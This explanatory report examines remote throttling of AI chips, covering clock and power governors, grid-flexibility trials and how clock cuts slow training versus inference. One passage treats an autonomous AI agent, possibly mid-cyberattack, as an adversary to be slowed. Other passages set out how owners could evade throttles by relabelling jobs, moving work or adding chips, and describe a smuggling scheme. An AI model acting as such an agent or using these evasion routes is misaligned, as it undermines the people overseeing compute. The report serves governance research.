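# Remote throttling of AI chips: limiting clocks, links and memory to restrict large-scale training

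## What sets an AI chip's speed, and what a remote throttle would change

A remote throttle is a proposed control that would let an outside authority slow the chips that train and run artificial intelligence (AI) without shutting them off, either by sending an order or by letting a licence expire. Supporters hope it would make training very large models impractical while allowing ordinary computing to continue. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) sorts 20 hardware controls by readiness and places remote throttling among those that still need research and development. Whether a throttle could do what supporters want depends on what limits a chip's speed, which varies with the kind of work.

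### Inside the chip, and between chips

An AI accelerator is a chip for the arithmetic of neural networks, which is mostly multiplying matrices, or large tables of numbers. The best-known accelerators are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs). An accelerator has thousands of arithmetic units, grouped into cores and timed by a clock, an electrical signal that ticks more than a billion times a second. Its peak speed is the number of operations the units complete per tick multiplied by the number of ticks per second. Nvidia's A100, a data-centre chip from 2020, completes about 221,000 operations per tick on 16-bit numbers and ticks up to 1.41 billion times a second, for a peak of about 312 trillion operations a second. Halving the clock rate would halve the peak.

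The units reach that peak only when the data they need arrives in time. Each core has a small, very fast store, which Nvidia calls shared memory. All the cores share a larger store, the level-2 (L2) cache, which keeps copies of recently used data on the chip. An on-chip network carries data between the cache and the cores. A large model is too big for either store, so it sits in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips beside the processor. HBM holds tens of gigabytes or more, but the original A100 can read only about 1.56 trillion bytes a second from it.

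Large models also need more than one chip. Within a server or rack, chips exchange data over a scale-up link such as Nvidia's NVLink. A slower scale-out network joins the servers and racks into a cluster. On the H100, the A100's successor, NVLink carries up to 450 gigabytes a second in each direction, compared with about 50 for the network card that usually serves each chip. Someone could slow the cluster at any of these points, from the clock to the network card.

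### What the chips are doing

Training sets a model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine how it behaves. The chips run a batch of text through the model, measure the error in its predictions, work backwards to find how each parameter should change, make the changes, and repeat the process with another batch. Inference means running the finished model with its parameters fixed. For each token (a word or part of a word), training takes about six operations per parameter and inference about two.

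Scale is the bigger difference. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives more than 100,000 H100s as a typical size for frontier training. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations. If each of 100,000 chips sustains 40% of a peak of about 10^15 operations a second, a run of 10^26 operations takes 10^26 / (100,000 × 0.4 × 10^15) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.

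Inference has two phases. In prefill, the chip processes the whole prompt at once. In decode, it generates the answer one token at a time and fetches the model's parameters from memory again for each new token. Operators reduce the fetches per token by serving many users together, so one fetch yields a token for each user, but the two phases still put very different demands on the chip.

One multiplication shows how. It comes from Ma and Forzani (2026), in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, a Princeton study that simulated an A100 and slowed parts of its memory system. The chip multiplies a table of M rows and 4,096 columns by a table of 4,096 rows and 12,288 columns, where M is the number of tokens it handles together. If every number takes two bytes and each table crosses the memory connection once, the chip gets this much arithmetic out of each byte:

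operations per byte = 1 / (1/M + 1/4,096 + 1/12,288)

Decode with 128 users (M = 128) performs about 123 operations per byte, and prefill of a 4,096-token prompt performs about 1,755. The A100 needs about 200 to keep its arithmetic units busy (312 trillion operations per second divided by 1.56 trillion bytes per second). Decode is therefore memory-bound, meaning its speed is limited by how fast data arrives from memory, while prefill is compute-bound, meaning its speed is limited by arithmetic. Training also processes long stretches of text at once, so its large multiplications resemble prefill. To a first approximation, a limit on arithmetic should therefore slow training more than decode, but it will also slow the reading of prompts.

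Engineers have three main ways to divide one model's training among many chips, and large runs usually combine them.

- Data parallelism gives each group of chips a full copy of the model and a different share of the text. After each step the groups combine their updates in an exchange called an all-reduce.
- Tensor parallelism cuts the individual matrices into pieces. The chips then have to swap partial results inside every layer of the model, which in practice calls for a scale-up link.
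- Pipeline parallelism puts successive layers on different chips, which pass their results along like stations on an assembly line. It needs much less communication, though chips can stand idle while they wait for their turn.

Inference on a large model also runs across multiple chips. O'Gara and colleagues reproduce a table of chip resources and the work that depends on each. It lists traffic over links such as NVLink under both distributed training and distributed inference, so a limit on the links would not affect training alone.

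### What counts as a remote throttle

Strictly, a remote throttle is a reversible limit on a chip's speed that someone other than the chip's operator can impose or lift after the chip has entered service. The chip keeps running under the limit, which may apply to its clock, caches, memory or links. A data centre that lowers its own chips' clocks to save electricity is throttling them, but not remotely in this sense, even if an outside authority might one day use the same circuits.

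The authority can send the chip an order to slow down, which works only if the order arrives, or the chip can slow down by itself unless it keeps receiving fresh permission, which is called a dead man's switch. The two methods also differ politically. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), published by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, sets out a design for expiring licences but states that it does not advocate a power to shut chips down remotely at will.

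An off-switch stops the chip from computing. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposed one made of thousands of small circuits, each of which halts a piece of essential logic when its authorisation runs out. In practice, a throttle can be hard to distinguish from an off-switch. Ansari describes a scheme from the research organisation RAND in which an unlicensed GPU drops to 1% of its computing performance, and classes it as an off-switch. By the definition above it is a throttle, because the chip still runs, but at that speed the 29-day training run would take about eight years.

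A static cap is a performance limit that the manufacturer builds in and nobody can change afterwards. The standard example is the reduced-bandwidth chips that Nvidia made for China under US export controls. Ma and Forzani object to such caps because they leave a chip permanently unable to run frontier AI, whereas a throttle would allow full speed until someone had a reason to intervene. One CNAS proposal has features of both. It would restrict fast communication to a certain number of chips, but the exporter could update the settings later, which makes it a throttle.

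A usage monitor measures and reports how a chip is used but does not slow it. Nvidia's software for monitoring fleets of GPUs, now called Fleet Intelligence, is an example. Customers choose to install it, and it sends readings such as power and memory use to an online dashboard. Nvidia states that the software cannot change a chip's configuration. An authority could still use a monitor's readings as grounds for throttling.

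### Smuggled chips, training limits and misbehaving AI

The most immediate use of a remote throttle is to make smuggled or stolen chips worth less. In May 2025 Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said there was no evidence that anyone was diverting AI chips. According to *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (2026), Huang told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that he did believe people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips in them. CNAS describes one smuggler who set up a shell company in Malaysia, ordered 2,400 AI chips from a reseller, installed them in a local data centre to fool inspectors and then shipped them to China.

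The adversary has physical possession of the chip, wants to avoid discovery and can keep the machine off the internet. Petrie chose a dead man's switch because no signal can be relied on to reach a shielded chip in an unknown place. The US Congress has so far concentrated on finding the chips. Its Chip Security Act would require a way to verify where advanced chips are. In November 2026 it was one of three chip-security bills under consideration for the Senate's annual defence bill, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Location checks could show that a chip had been diverted, while a throttle would reduce what the new owner could do with it.

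Other authors want to enforce a limit or a pause on training. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) presents chip licences as a way to prevent unregulated training of dangerous frontier models, though its design disables unlicensed chips rather than slowing them. In October 2023 the US Commerce Department asked for hardware that could limit the training of large models with worrying capabilities, and suggested that chips containing it might be exempt from export controls.

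A remote throttle may have to work against the chips' lawful owner, a company or government with thousands of chips, capable engineers and plenty of legitimate work to run. That owner may also try to defeat it openly. Petrie's off-switch design is meant mainly to stop a covert project with a billion dollars and, more ambitiously, a state working openly. Frontier training needs chips in bulk, which helps the defender. The design is meant to prevent unauthorised use of 10,000 chips or more, so unlocking a few dozen in a laboratory would not defeat it.

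Ma and Forzani consider a different adversary, an AI model that runs as an autonomous agent and may have broad access to its host computer's software. They also allow for a human accomplice, but assume that neither can alter the chip's circuits. On slower hardware, such a system could either produce work of the same quality more slowly, which would give people time to investigate, or keep up its pace by switching to a weaker model.

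The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require officials to consider measures that include throttling a system's inference rate, its users' access or its allocation of computing power. According to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), developers of the most powerful systems would have to keep the ability to slow them or shut them down, and the Secretary of Homeland Security could order them to do so. Developers might meet these requirements with software in their own data centres. The target is also a deployed agent rather than a training run. Such an agent acts through inference, so a throttle designed to block training and spare inference would do little against it.

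### Five tests for a throttle

A throttle has to slow training substantially to be more than a nuisance. Engineers usually report a slowdown as the fraction of performance lost, where performance is one divided by running time. If that fraction is d, the job takes 1/(1 − d) times as long, so a 50% loss doubles the running time and an 80% loss multiplies it by five. At one-eighth speed, the 29-day run would take nearly eight months. This would seriously delay the run but not stop it, and an owner with spare chips could recover some of the time by adding them.

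Selectivity is how much more the throttle slows the targeted work than other work. One simple measure is the targeted work's slowdown divided by the other work's slowdown. If training takes five times as long and everything else takes 1.25 times as long, the selectivity is four. A throttle that slows everything equally has a selectivity of one, so ordinary work can continue, but it is slowed as much as training.

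How quickly a throttle takes effect depends heavily on how the command arrives. In Ma and Forzani's simulations of prefill, performance settled at its new level within about 5,000 to 80,000 clock ticks, which is less than 60 millionths of a second on an A100. Throttling a chip by letting its licence lapse is much slower. Petrie suggests that licences should last for days, so that a broken connection does not stop lawful users, but this means a chip with three days left on its licence can run at full speed until then. That delay hardly matters against a smuggler, but it would make licence expiry useless against an AI agent in the middle of a cyberattack.

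A remote throttle would require extra circuitry and engineering time, and it might slow chips for lawful users. The largest drawback may be the time it would take. CNAS estimated in *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) that leading firms could develop adequately secured mechanisms in 18 months to four years, and Ansari cites another four years before enough chips would have them. O'Gara and colleagues therefore highly value methods that could work on chips already sold.

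How much tamper resistance a chip needs depends on who is attacking it. CNAS distinguishes three settings. In a minimally adversarial setting, attackers spend little and greatly fear discovery. In a covertly adversarial one, they will spend heavily but still want to stay hidden, as a smuggler would. In an openly adversarial one, they spend heavily and do not care who knows, as a state might after abandoning a treaty. CNAS notes that manufacturers do not typically design the security of today's commercial chips to withstand a well-funded attacker with physical access to the hardware.

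## The clock and power governors chips already have

AI chips already contain much of what a clock throttle would need. Each has a governor, made up of circuits and firmware (low-level software), that continually sets the chip's clock and voltage within given limits. Chipmakers include governors to keep chips from overheating or drawing too much power, and data-centre operators also use them to save electricity. Whether an outside authority could use them too depends on how much the governors can slow a chip and who controls their settings.

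### Why a fast clock takes so much power

Many of a chip's transistors switch on or off at every tick of the clock, and each switch charges or discharges a tiny amount of electrical capacitance. The power this takes, known as dynamic power, is roughly:

dynamic power ≈ capacitance × voltage² × clock rate

A faster clock usually needs a higher voltage, because the transistors have less time to switch between ticks. *GreenLLM* (2025), a study of the energy used in inference, treats voltage as proportional to the clock rate, which makes power proportional to the cube of the clock rate. By that rule, cutting the clock by 10% leaves 0.9³ = 73% of the dynamic power, and halving it leaves an eighth. Real savings are smaller because the voltage cannot fall below the level at which the transistors work reliably, and a chip leaks some current at any clock rate.

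Operators therefore have a reason to slow their chips a little, but not a lot. In *GreenLLM*'s tests of a 14-billion-parameter model on A100s, energy use dropped sharply as the clock rose from 400 megahertz (MHz, millions of ticks a second) to about 900 or 1,000 MHz, then climbed again above roughly 1,200 MHz. *Energy-Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, an Nvidia study by Sharma, Vegesna and Zhang (2026), explains why the lowest clock is not always the most efficient. The work takes longer, and every chip involved draws power until it is done, so a deep throttle would waste electricity as well as time.

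### How the governor works

Engineers call the adjustment of a running chip's voltage and clock dynamic voltage and frequency scaling (DVFS). Nvidia does not disclose exactly how its governor works, and *Reducing Compute Waste in LLMs through Kernel-Level DVFS* (2026) notes that the behaviour differs between generations of chips. The documentation from Nvidia and its rival AMD still makes the main steps clear:

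1. Sensors measure the chip's power draw and the temperatures of its core and memory. AMD's chips also monitor the voltage regulators that supply them, and some track electrical current.
2. The governor compares each reading with a limit. Several power limits can apply at once, in which case the lowest one counts.
3. If a reading is too high, the governor lowers the clock and the voltage together, following a stored curve that matches voltages to clock rates. If every reading is within its limit, it raises the clock towards the highest rate allowed.
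4. The sensors take new readings and the loop repeats.

Suppose an administrator lowers an A100's power limit from its usual 400 watts to 300. If the chip is running a heavy workload, the next reading will be over the limit, and the governor will lower the clock until power falls to 300 watts. Under the cube rule, the clock would settle at the cube root of 300/400, or about 91% of its earlier rate. The actual slowdown would be somewhat larger, because memory and leakage use power that barely falls with the core clock. Even so, cutting the chip's power by a quarter would normally lower its clock rate by much less than a quarter.

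Without such a cap, the governor tends to keep the clock high. Sharma and colleagues found that it ran H100s near their peak of 1,980 MHz even when the chips were waiting for others. Their software lowered the clock at such moments and during training, which saved up to 16.9% of the energy per token and reduced throughput, the work completed per second, by 1.4%.

Changing the clock through Nvidia's ordinary software took more than 100 milliseconds on the consumer graphics card in *Reducing Compute Waste in LLMs through Kernel-Level DVFS*. That is over a thousand times longer than Ma and Forzani's simulated memory throttles took to settle, but the delay hardly matters in a training run that lasts weeks.

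### The limits an administrator can set

Nvidia documents two main ways to slow a chip with nvidia-smi, its command-line management tool. An administrator can lock the core clock to a chosen rate or range, or cap the chip's power at a chosen number of watts. An administrator can also lock the separate memory clock, although on the H100's generation the change takes effect only when the chip next initialises. On the newer Rubin generation, an administrator can shift the whole voltage curve so that each voltage produces a slower clock. AMD's throttling guide, *GPU violations*, describes similar limits on the core and memory clocks of some MI300X and later data-centre models.

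A power cap is a weak way to throttle a chip. Under the cube rule, where power scales with the cube of clock speed, halving the power would lower the clock by only about 21%, and the cap can't be set below each chip's minimum power limit.

A clock lock can slow a chip much further. Sharma and colleagues held waiting H100s at 345 MHz, about 17% of their peak. At that rate, compute-bound work would take nearly six times as long, and the 29-day training run described earlier would last about five and a half months. An H100 may accept even lower rates. Nvidia gives no single minimum in its manual, since administrators can query each chip for its supported clocks. It also notes that the hardware sometimes runs below the lowest rate software can set. The consumer card in *Reducing Compute Waste in LLMs through Kernel-Level DVFS* goes down to 210 MHz, a tenth of its maximum.

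These settings could seriously delay a training run, but they don't slow a chip nearly enough to meet the 1% limit in the RAND licensing scheme, which would mean a clock of about 20 MHz on an H100. Slowing a chip that much would probably require another mechanism, such as disabling most of the cores. Lowering the core clock can also slow work that depends mainly on moving data, because on Nvidia's GPUs that clock drives the caches as well as the arithmetic units.

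Both kinds of limit are easy to remove. One nvidia-smi command restores the default clocks, and another raises the power cap. Nvidia's cap for a whole module, which can include a GPU and an ordinary processor, returns to its default whenever the operating system unloads the driver, the software it uses to control the chip. An authority that relied on these settings would need the owner not to change them.

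### Throttle reasons and emergency brakes

When a chip runs below its top speed, an administrator can look up the cause. Nvidia's *NvmlClocksEventReasons* lists the reasons its GPUs report, and the main ones appear below. Each hardware slowdown is an emergency measure that cuts the core clock by at least half, so an H100 running at 1,980 MHz drops to 990 MHz or less.

| Reason for throttling | What triggers it | Effect on the core clock |
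|---|---|---|
| Software power cap | The chip would exceed its power limit | Falls as far as necessary |
| Software thermal slowdown | The core or memory would exceed its maximum operating temperature | Falls as far as necessary |
| Hardware thermal slowdown | The temperature is too high | Falls by half or more |
| Hardware slowdown for excess power | Power draw is too high and a fast protection circuit reacts | Falls by half or more |
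| Hardware power brake | A signal arrives from outside the chip, for example from the server's power supply | Falls by half or more |
| Sync boost | An administrator has grouped the chip with others | Matches the slowest chip in the group |

AMD has a comparable list. Its emergency measure is PROCHOT, short for "processor hot", which slows a chip at a critical temperature, though the guide does not specify by how much. On recent data-centre models, AMD's software also reports the share of time a chip spends throttled. A thermal reading of 50% means the chip ran at reduced clocks for half of the sampling period. An authority could use this record to check whether a throttle had been in force, provided it could trust the software.

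The power brake is the feature of current chips that most resembles a remote throttle. A signal from outside the chip slows it sharply but leaves it running. Dell's *PowerEdge*, a support article about servers with H100s, describes cases of poor GPU performance in which the log shows that the power brake is active. But the brake protects the server's electrical supply, and the signal normally starts inside the same server. Someone with physical access could presumably disconnect it.

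No clock setting can override these protections on any Nvidia GPU, according to a reply in the Nvidia developer forum thread *How to force/lock SM and Memory clocks on RTX 5090 (Headless Linux)*. Current chips therefore already enforce some limits regardless of what their owners want. A remote throttle could work at the same level, but the manufacturer would have to add a way for the chip to receive an outsider's order and check that it was genuine.

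### From the order to the chip

An order to slow down passes through several layers of software before the clock changes. *Turning AI Data Centers into Grid-Interactive Assets* (Colangelo, Coskun and colleagues, 2025) describes this path for Conductor, Emerald AI's program for reducing data centres' power use when electricity is scarce. Conductor's central software writes a new power cap to a shared data store. A process on each server monitors the store and, when the cap changes, runs the tool nvidia-smi, which passes the new cap to the driver. The chip's governor then sets a clock and voltage that keep power within the cap.

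The data centre's operator controls most of this path. It decides whether to install Conductor and which jobs the program may slow. On each server, changing the cap with nvidia-smi requires root access, meaning full administrative control of the operating system. Nvidia's *Device Commands*, the documentation for an earlier version of its management library, describes how an administrator can open certain restricted controls to ordinary users until the driver unloads.

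The manufacturer decides what the operator can do with that access. A power cap must lie between the minimum and maximum that the chip reports. The hardware sets the voltage, and software can influence it only by requesting a clock rate.

Many servers offer another route through a baseboard management controller, a small separate computer on the motherboard that works even when the main operating system is off. Data-centre staff use it to monitor and manage servers remotely. Whoever has its password controls it, and that is normally the owner or a contractor. Nvidia also mentions a power setting called the EDPp multiplier that nvidia-smi cannot change, but Nvidia intends it for system administrators, not outsiders.

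None of these published interfaces lets an outside party override the owner. Nvidia's commands for limiting clocks and power require root or administrator rights, and AMD's instructions for setting clock limits also require administrator access. Neither company describes a government-signed command that would work over the administrator's objection. Licensing proposals would add that kind of check to the chip. For now, an outsider can slow someone else's chips only by persuading the owner or obtaining the owner's access.

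### Slowing chips for the electricity grid

Electricity companies have already tried to persuade data centre owners to reduce their power use when demand peaks. Owners who can do this may be able to connect to the grid sooner, which gives them a reason to accept outside requests.

Colangelo and colleagues, most of whom work at Emerald AI, tested Conductor in May 2025 on 256 A100s in an Oracle data centre in Phoenix, Arizona. On two days, the cluster cut its power by 25% for three hours during peak demand, with 15 minutes to ramp down and another 15 to recover. The team also simulated a Californian power emergency from 2020. The cluster cut its power by 15%, then by a further 10% when the emergency worsened.

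The team sorted jobs by how much delay their users could tolerate. Conductor did not slow "Flex 0" jobs, such as answering users in real time, which had to run at full speed. Jobs in the other three tiers could lose up to 10%, 25% or 50% of their average throughput over three to six hours. In one mix of work, training new models belonged to the most flexible tier, fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) to the two most flexible, and inference to Flex 0. The team ran 33 experiments with 212 jobs, and no job lost more throughput than its tier allowed.

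The 25% figure from Phoenix did not come from throttling alone. In one of the two peak-demand events, Conductor combined power caps with pausing some jobs. In the other, it used no power caps and instead paused jobs and reduced the number of chips assigned to them. The team had also profiled each job beforehand, so Conductor could predict how a given cut would affect that job.

A later trial in London came closer to a remote order. In *Power-Flexible AI Data Centers*, Williams, Colangelo and colleagues (2026) ran 96 Nvidia Blackwell Ultra GPUs for five days on a mix of fine-tuning, other training and batch inference, which processes queries in bulk rather than answering users live. This time the software did not know when jobs would start or finish. Staff at National Grid, the British grid company, and EPRI, an American electricity research institute, sent 22 requests through an online portal,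 some without warning.

In response to a request that simulated the effects of a 2019 lightning strike on the British grid, the cluster cut its power by about 30% within 40 seconds. In other tests it cut power by 40% in about a minute and held cuts of 10% to 40% for two to ten hours. It met every target, and high-priority jobs kept nearly all their throughput because the software capped or delayed less important work.

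Williams and colleagues also tried moving work between cities. They set up 80 H100s each in Virginia and Illinois to serve the same language model, and sent both groups simulated user requests. Then they capped every chip in Virginia at 375 watts for three hours and took some out of service. Software redirected requests to Illinois, where output rose to match the fall in Virginia. In Virginia, the average wait for the first token of an answer grew by only about 30 milliseconds. Moving work this way helps the grid, but it would be a problem for an authority trying to restrict a company's total computing power. The company could move work to any chips the throttle did not reach, at least if the work was as easy to divide as inference.

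Commercial interest is growing. *Emerald AI, Google and NVIDIA Launch Alliance* (Parker, 2026) announced a coalition in September 2026 to promote data centres that adjust their electricity use to conditions on the grid. But the practice is not yet routine. Utilities and data-centre companies were still looking for common operating guidelines in June, according to *Data centers are ready to negotiate flexibility for speed* (Trabish, 2026).

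The trials show that an outside organisation can request a slowdown and get it in under a minute while important work continues. Conductor often slowed training and spared live inference, which is the selectivity that supporters of a remote throttle want. But this depended on honest job labels rather than anything in the chips, so an owner could protect a forbidden training run by labelling it Flex 0.

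The cuts were also mild compared with a serious limit on frontier training, which might have to remove 80% of performance for months on 100,000 chips. The deepest cut reduced the cluster's power by 40%. If power caps alone had produced it, the cube rule implies that clocks fell by only about 16%, although memory and leakage would make the true figure larger. The longest cut lasted ten hours, and the largest cluster had 256 chips.

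The trials also did not include an owner trying to cheat by raising the power caps again, disconnecting the portal or falsifying the readings. In London, the team did compare the chips' own power readings with those from meters on the server racks, a check an outside authority might also use to detect tampering. The data-centre company supplied the meter readings.

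## What slower clocks do to training and to other work

Deeper clock cuts than those in the grid trials would most slow the jobs that spend the largest share of their running time limited by core clock speed.

### How the slowdown depends on the work

Suppose that a share c of a job's running time depends on the core clock, and that the rest depends on other things, such as how fast data arrives from memory. If the clock falls from f0 to f, the first part takes f0/f times as long and the rest takes as long as before:

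new time ÷ old time = c × (f0/f) + (1 − c)

For illustration, a job that depends heavily on the clock might have c = 0.9, and one that hardly depends on it might have c = 0.1. At a quarter of the normal clock speed, the first would take 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 = 3.7 times as long, and the second 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 = 1.3 times as long.

| Clock, as a share of f0 | Slowdown at c = 0.9 | Slowdown at c = 0.1 | Selectivity |
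|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 1.3 times | 1.03 times | 1.3 |
| 50% | 1.9 times | 1.1 times | 1.7 |
| 25% | 3.7 times | 1.3 times | 2.8 |
| 10% | 9.1 times | 1.9 times | 4.8 |

Selectivity improves as the clock falls, but with these values it can never exceed 0.9/0.1 = 9.

Training and prefill are close to the first case because they are largely compute-bound, although communication between chips and waiting bring c below 1. Decode is close to the second because it is usually memory-bound. The chip's arithmetic units are idle for much of decode, and a slower clock mostly uses up that idle time.

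The formula simplifies by treating c as fixed. A chip can fetch data and compute at the same time, so an operation takes roughly as long as the slower of the two. In the A100 multiplication described earlier, the chip needs about 200 operations per byte to keep its arithmetic units busy at full clock, but only 50 at a quarter of the clock. Decode for 128 users performs about 123 operations per byte. It would therefore lose no speed until the clock fell to about 61% of its peak, and below that it would slow in proportion to the clock, as prefill does. At a quarter of the clock, decode would take about 2.5 times as long and prefill four times as long. The selectivity would stay at about 1.6 however much further the clock fell. Decode for fewer than about 50 users would hardly slow at all at a quarter of the clock.

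Slower clocks hurt inference on real chips more than this estimate suggests. *PowerSlider* (2026), a study of how to serve language models when electricity is short, varied the clock of an A100 at five batch sizes (the number of requests the chip handles together). With fewer than 128 requests, throughput stopped rising before the clock reached its maximum of 1,410 MHz, and smaller batches reached this limit at lower clock speeds. With more than 128, any cut in the clock reduced throughput proportionally. Busy services use large batches because they are cheaper, so a throttle would most hurt the inference that serves the most people at once.

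### Measurements on training and similar work

The formula holds up well on work that is nearly all arithmetic. In *Instruction-Aware Transfer of GPU Implementation Crossovers* (2026), a profiling tool locked the clock of Nvidia's GB200 at 1,094 MHz instead of 2,062 MHz. The main routines of a physics simulation then took 1.82 to 1.84 times as long, which implies a c of about 0.93 to 0.95. For AI work, *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) describes a test that ran very large matrix multiplications on Nvidia's B300 until the chips hit their power limit. The median clock fell by 18%, from 1,174 to 960 MHz, and median throughput fell by 15%.

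As those B300 clocks suggest, heavy work already runs well below a chip's top speed. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (2026) recorded an average of 1,352 MHz during sustained matrix multiplication on an H100, which can reach 1,980 MHz. A lock at 1,400 MHz would barely affect such work. A lock at 345 MHz, the rate at which Sharma and colleagues held waiting H100s, would slow it by a factor of about 3.9, rather than the 5.7 calculated from the top speed. The formula's f0 therefore has to be the clock at which the job really runs. An authority that sets its limit as a percentage of the advertised maximum will get a weaker throttle than it expects.

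The broadest measurements of whole training jobs come from experiments that capped the chips' power. In *Characterizing Job Power Elasticity for Power-Flexible AI Training* (2026), Colangelo, Dawson and colleagues trained four models of 21 to 71 billion parameters in 131 runs on 8 to 32 H200s, capping each chip at between 200 watts and its full 700. The H200 has the same arithmetic speed as the H100 but faster memory. The caps lowered the core clock and left the memory clock almost unchanged. *Architectural Trade-offs in the Energy-Efficient Era* (2026) found the same on both the H100 and the H200, at every cap from 200 to 700 watts.

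Colangelo and colleagues divided the percentage of power each job lost by the percentage of throughput it lost, then averaged this ratio over the power caps. A higher ratio means the job loses less throughput for a given cut in power. The median was 1.27 for dense models, which use all their parameters on every token. It was 1.43 for the initial training of mixture-of-experts models, which use only a few of their many sub-networks on each token and so do less arithmetic for the data they move. It was 2.10 for fine-tuning mixture-of-experts models. At these ratios, a 10% cut in power would reduce throughput by about 8%, 7% and 5% respectively. Six comparisons on H100s gave similar results.

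These figures suggest that power cuts slow training more than the cube rule implies. On an H200, a 40% cut in power at a ratio of 1.27 would reduce dense training throughput by about 31%, while the cube rule predicts 16%. The figures also show that a throttle would slow dense models the most. But the runs lasted only 30 minutes each and the largest used 32 chips, so they leave out most of the communication that slows a frontier run and would lower its c.

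Reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, responds very differently to slower clocks. The model writes many answers, a program scores them, and the chips update the parameters to favour the better ones. Writing the answers is inference, mostly decode. Sharma and colleagues ran this process on a 30-billion-parameter model, with 8 H100s writing answers and 32 doing the updates. Lowering the clocks to 1,500 MHz on the chips writing answers and 1,200 MHz on those doing updates reduced throughput by 0.36%. In a run with a 49-billion-parameter model, they held the 64 chips doing the updates at 810 MHz, 41% of their peak, and throughput fell by 1.8%. Each group spent part of its time waiting for the other, so the extra computing time mostly replaced time the chips would have spent waiting.

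A throttle that spares inference would therefore spare much of reinforcement learning, at least until the clock fell far enough to use up the waiting time. This is a serious gap because reinforcement learning can take a lot of computing. Turning the open model Olmo 3 32B into a reasoning model took 17 times as much energy as producing the corresponding instruction-tuned version, according to figures that Sharma and colleagues cite, and most of the difference came from generating answers.

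### Measurements on inference

Decode can run at much slower clocks with little loss of speed. Ma, Afzal and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Power Capping in LLM Decode*, ran five models of about 4 billion parameters on a single H200 and locked its core clock at five rates between 390 and 1,980 MHz. When the models generated about 1,000 tokens for each of up to 32 simultaneous requests, lowering the clock to 780 MHz reduced throughput by about 1% or less, with one exception that lost 4%. A 1% loss at that clock implies a c below 0.01. With a single request, three of the five models kept their full speed even at 390 MHz.

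As an answer grows, the chip has to read back more intermediate results for each new token, and in these tests decode then became sensitive to the clock. With 16 or more requests and answers of 16,000 tokens, the two models with the most common design needed 1,590 MHz to stay within 5% of full throughput. AI agents and reasoning models often produce long outputs, so a deep throttle would slow them more than it would slow a short chat.

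Some of the tolerance came from the software. Ma and colleagues ran the models in a mode that leaves the chip idle while the host computer prepares each operation, and for 1,000-token answers the H200 was working less than half the time. At a slower clock, the chip's work extended into this idle time without delaying the answers. Software that removes the idle time would leave less room to absorb the slowdown, so a throttle would probably slow a well-tuned commercial service more than these tests suggest.

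Good measurements of prefill at very low clocks are harder to find. On an H200, Ma and colleagues found that the main multiplications in prefill ran at the limit set by the clock, so a lower clock slows them directly. *Characterizing LLM Inference Energy-Performance Tradeoffs across Workloads and GPU Scaling* (2025) measured prefill and decode separately on a GPU with a top clock of 2,842 MHz. At the lowest clock tested, prefill took 7% to 26% longer and decode time changed by less than 1%. Prefill slowed more than decode, which fits the theory, but the slowdown was small, which suggests that much of the prefill time in those tests did not depend on the clock either. A service that reads long documents on large models would have a higher c, and its users would wait noticeably longer for an answer to begin.

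Power caps are a blunter way to slow inference. They have little effect down to some level and a large effect below it. On the H200, a cap of 280 watts changed decode throughput by less than 3% for short answers, because the chip drew little more than that without a cap. With large batches and long answers, the same cap cut throughput by up to 44%. *Where Does the Energy Go?* (2026) found a sharper drop on Nvidia's Blackwell generation. A model answering one request at a time generated about 48 tokens a second under caps of 400, 500 and 600 watts, but was 3.1 times slower at 300 watts. An authority that wanted to spare inference would do better to limit the clock directly, since the cap at which decode slows sharply varies with the chip and the job.

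### A large run at a quarter of the clock

The formula can be applied to a run of 10^26 operations on 20,000 H100s. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) puts the H100's peak at about 990 teraFLOP/s, or trillion operations a second, on 16-bit numbers. The more exact figure is 989. If the chips sustain 40% of that, the run takes:

10^26 ÷ (20,000 × 0.4 × 989 × 10^12) = 12.6 million seconds, or about 146 days

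At a quarter of the normal clock speed, the run would take about 585 days, or more than 19 months, if it were wholly compute-bound. With c = 0.9, it would take about 541 days. Either delay would matter to a company whose competitors release new models every few months. Under the same throttle, decode with c = 0.1 would run at 77% of its normal speed.

### Adding chips, or waiting

The main objection to a uniform clock cut is that it resembles confiscation. For compute-bound work, 20,000 chips at a quarter of their speed do as much as 5,000 at full speed. Seizing 15,000 of the chips would have the same effect on training and would need no new hardware. The owner could also offset the throttle by using four times as many chips, or could wait longer for the run to finish. An owner with 100,000 H100s could use all of them for the run and finish in about 117 days despite the throttle, sooner than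 with 20,000 unthrottled chips.

A throttle has some advantages over seizure. The authority can reverse it within moments and does not have to find the chips. It also leaves the memory of all 20,000 chips working at full speed, so decode loses much less than the three-quarters it would lose to confiscation. But the objection holds for compute-bound training, where the throttle's value depends on how hard it is for the owner to add chips.

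Batch size sets one limit. In training, a larger batch of text gives more chips something to do. Beyond the critical batch size, though, enlarging it hardly reduces the number of updates the model needs, so extra chips save little time. Zhang, Morwani and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?*, trained models of 85 million to 1.2 billion parameters and found that the critical size grows mainly with the amount of training data. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) uses this formula, where D is the number of training tokens:

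critical batch size in tokens = 22.91 × D^0.47

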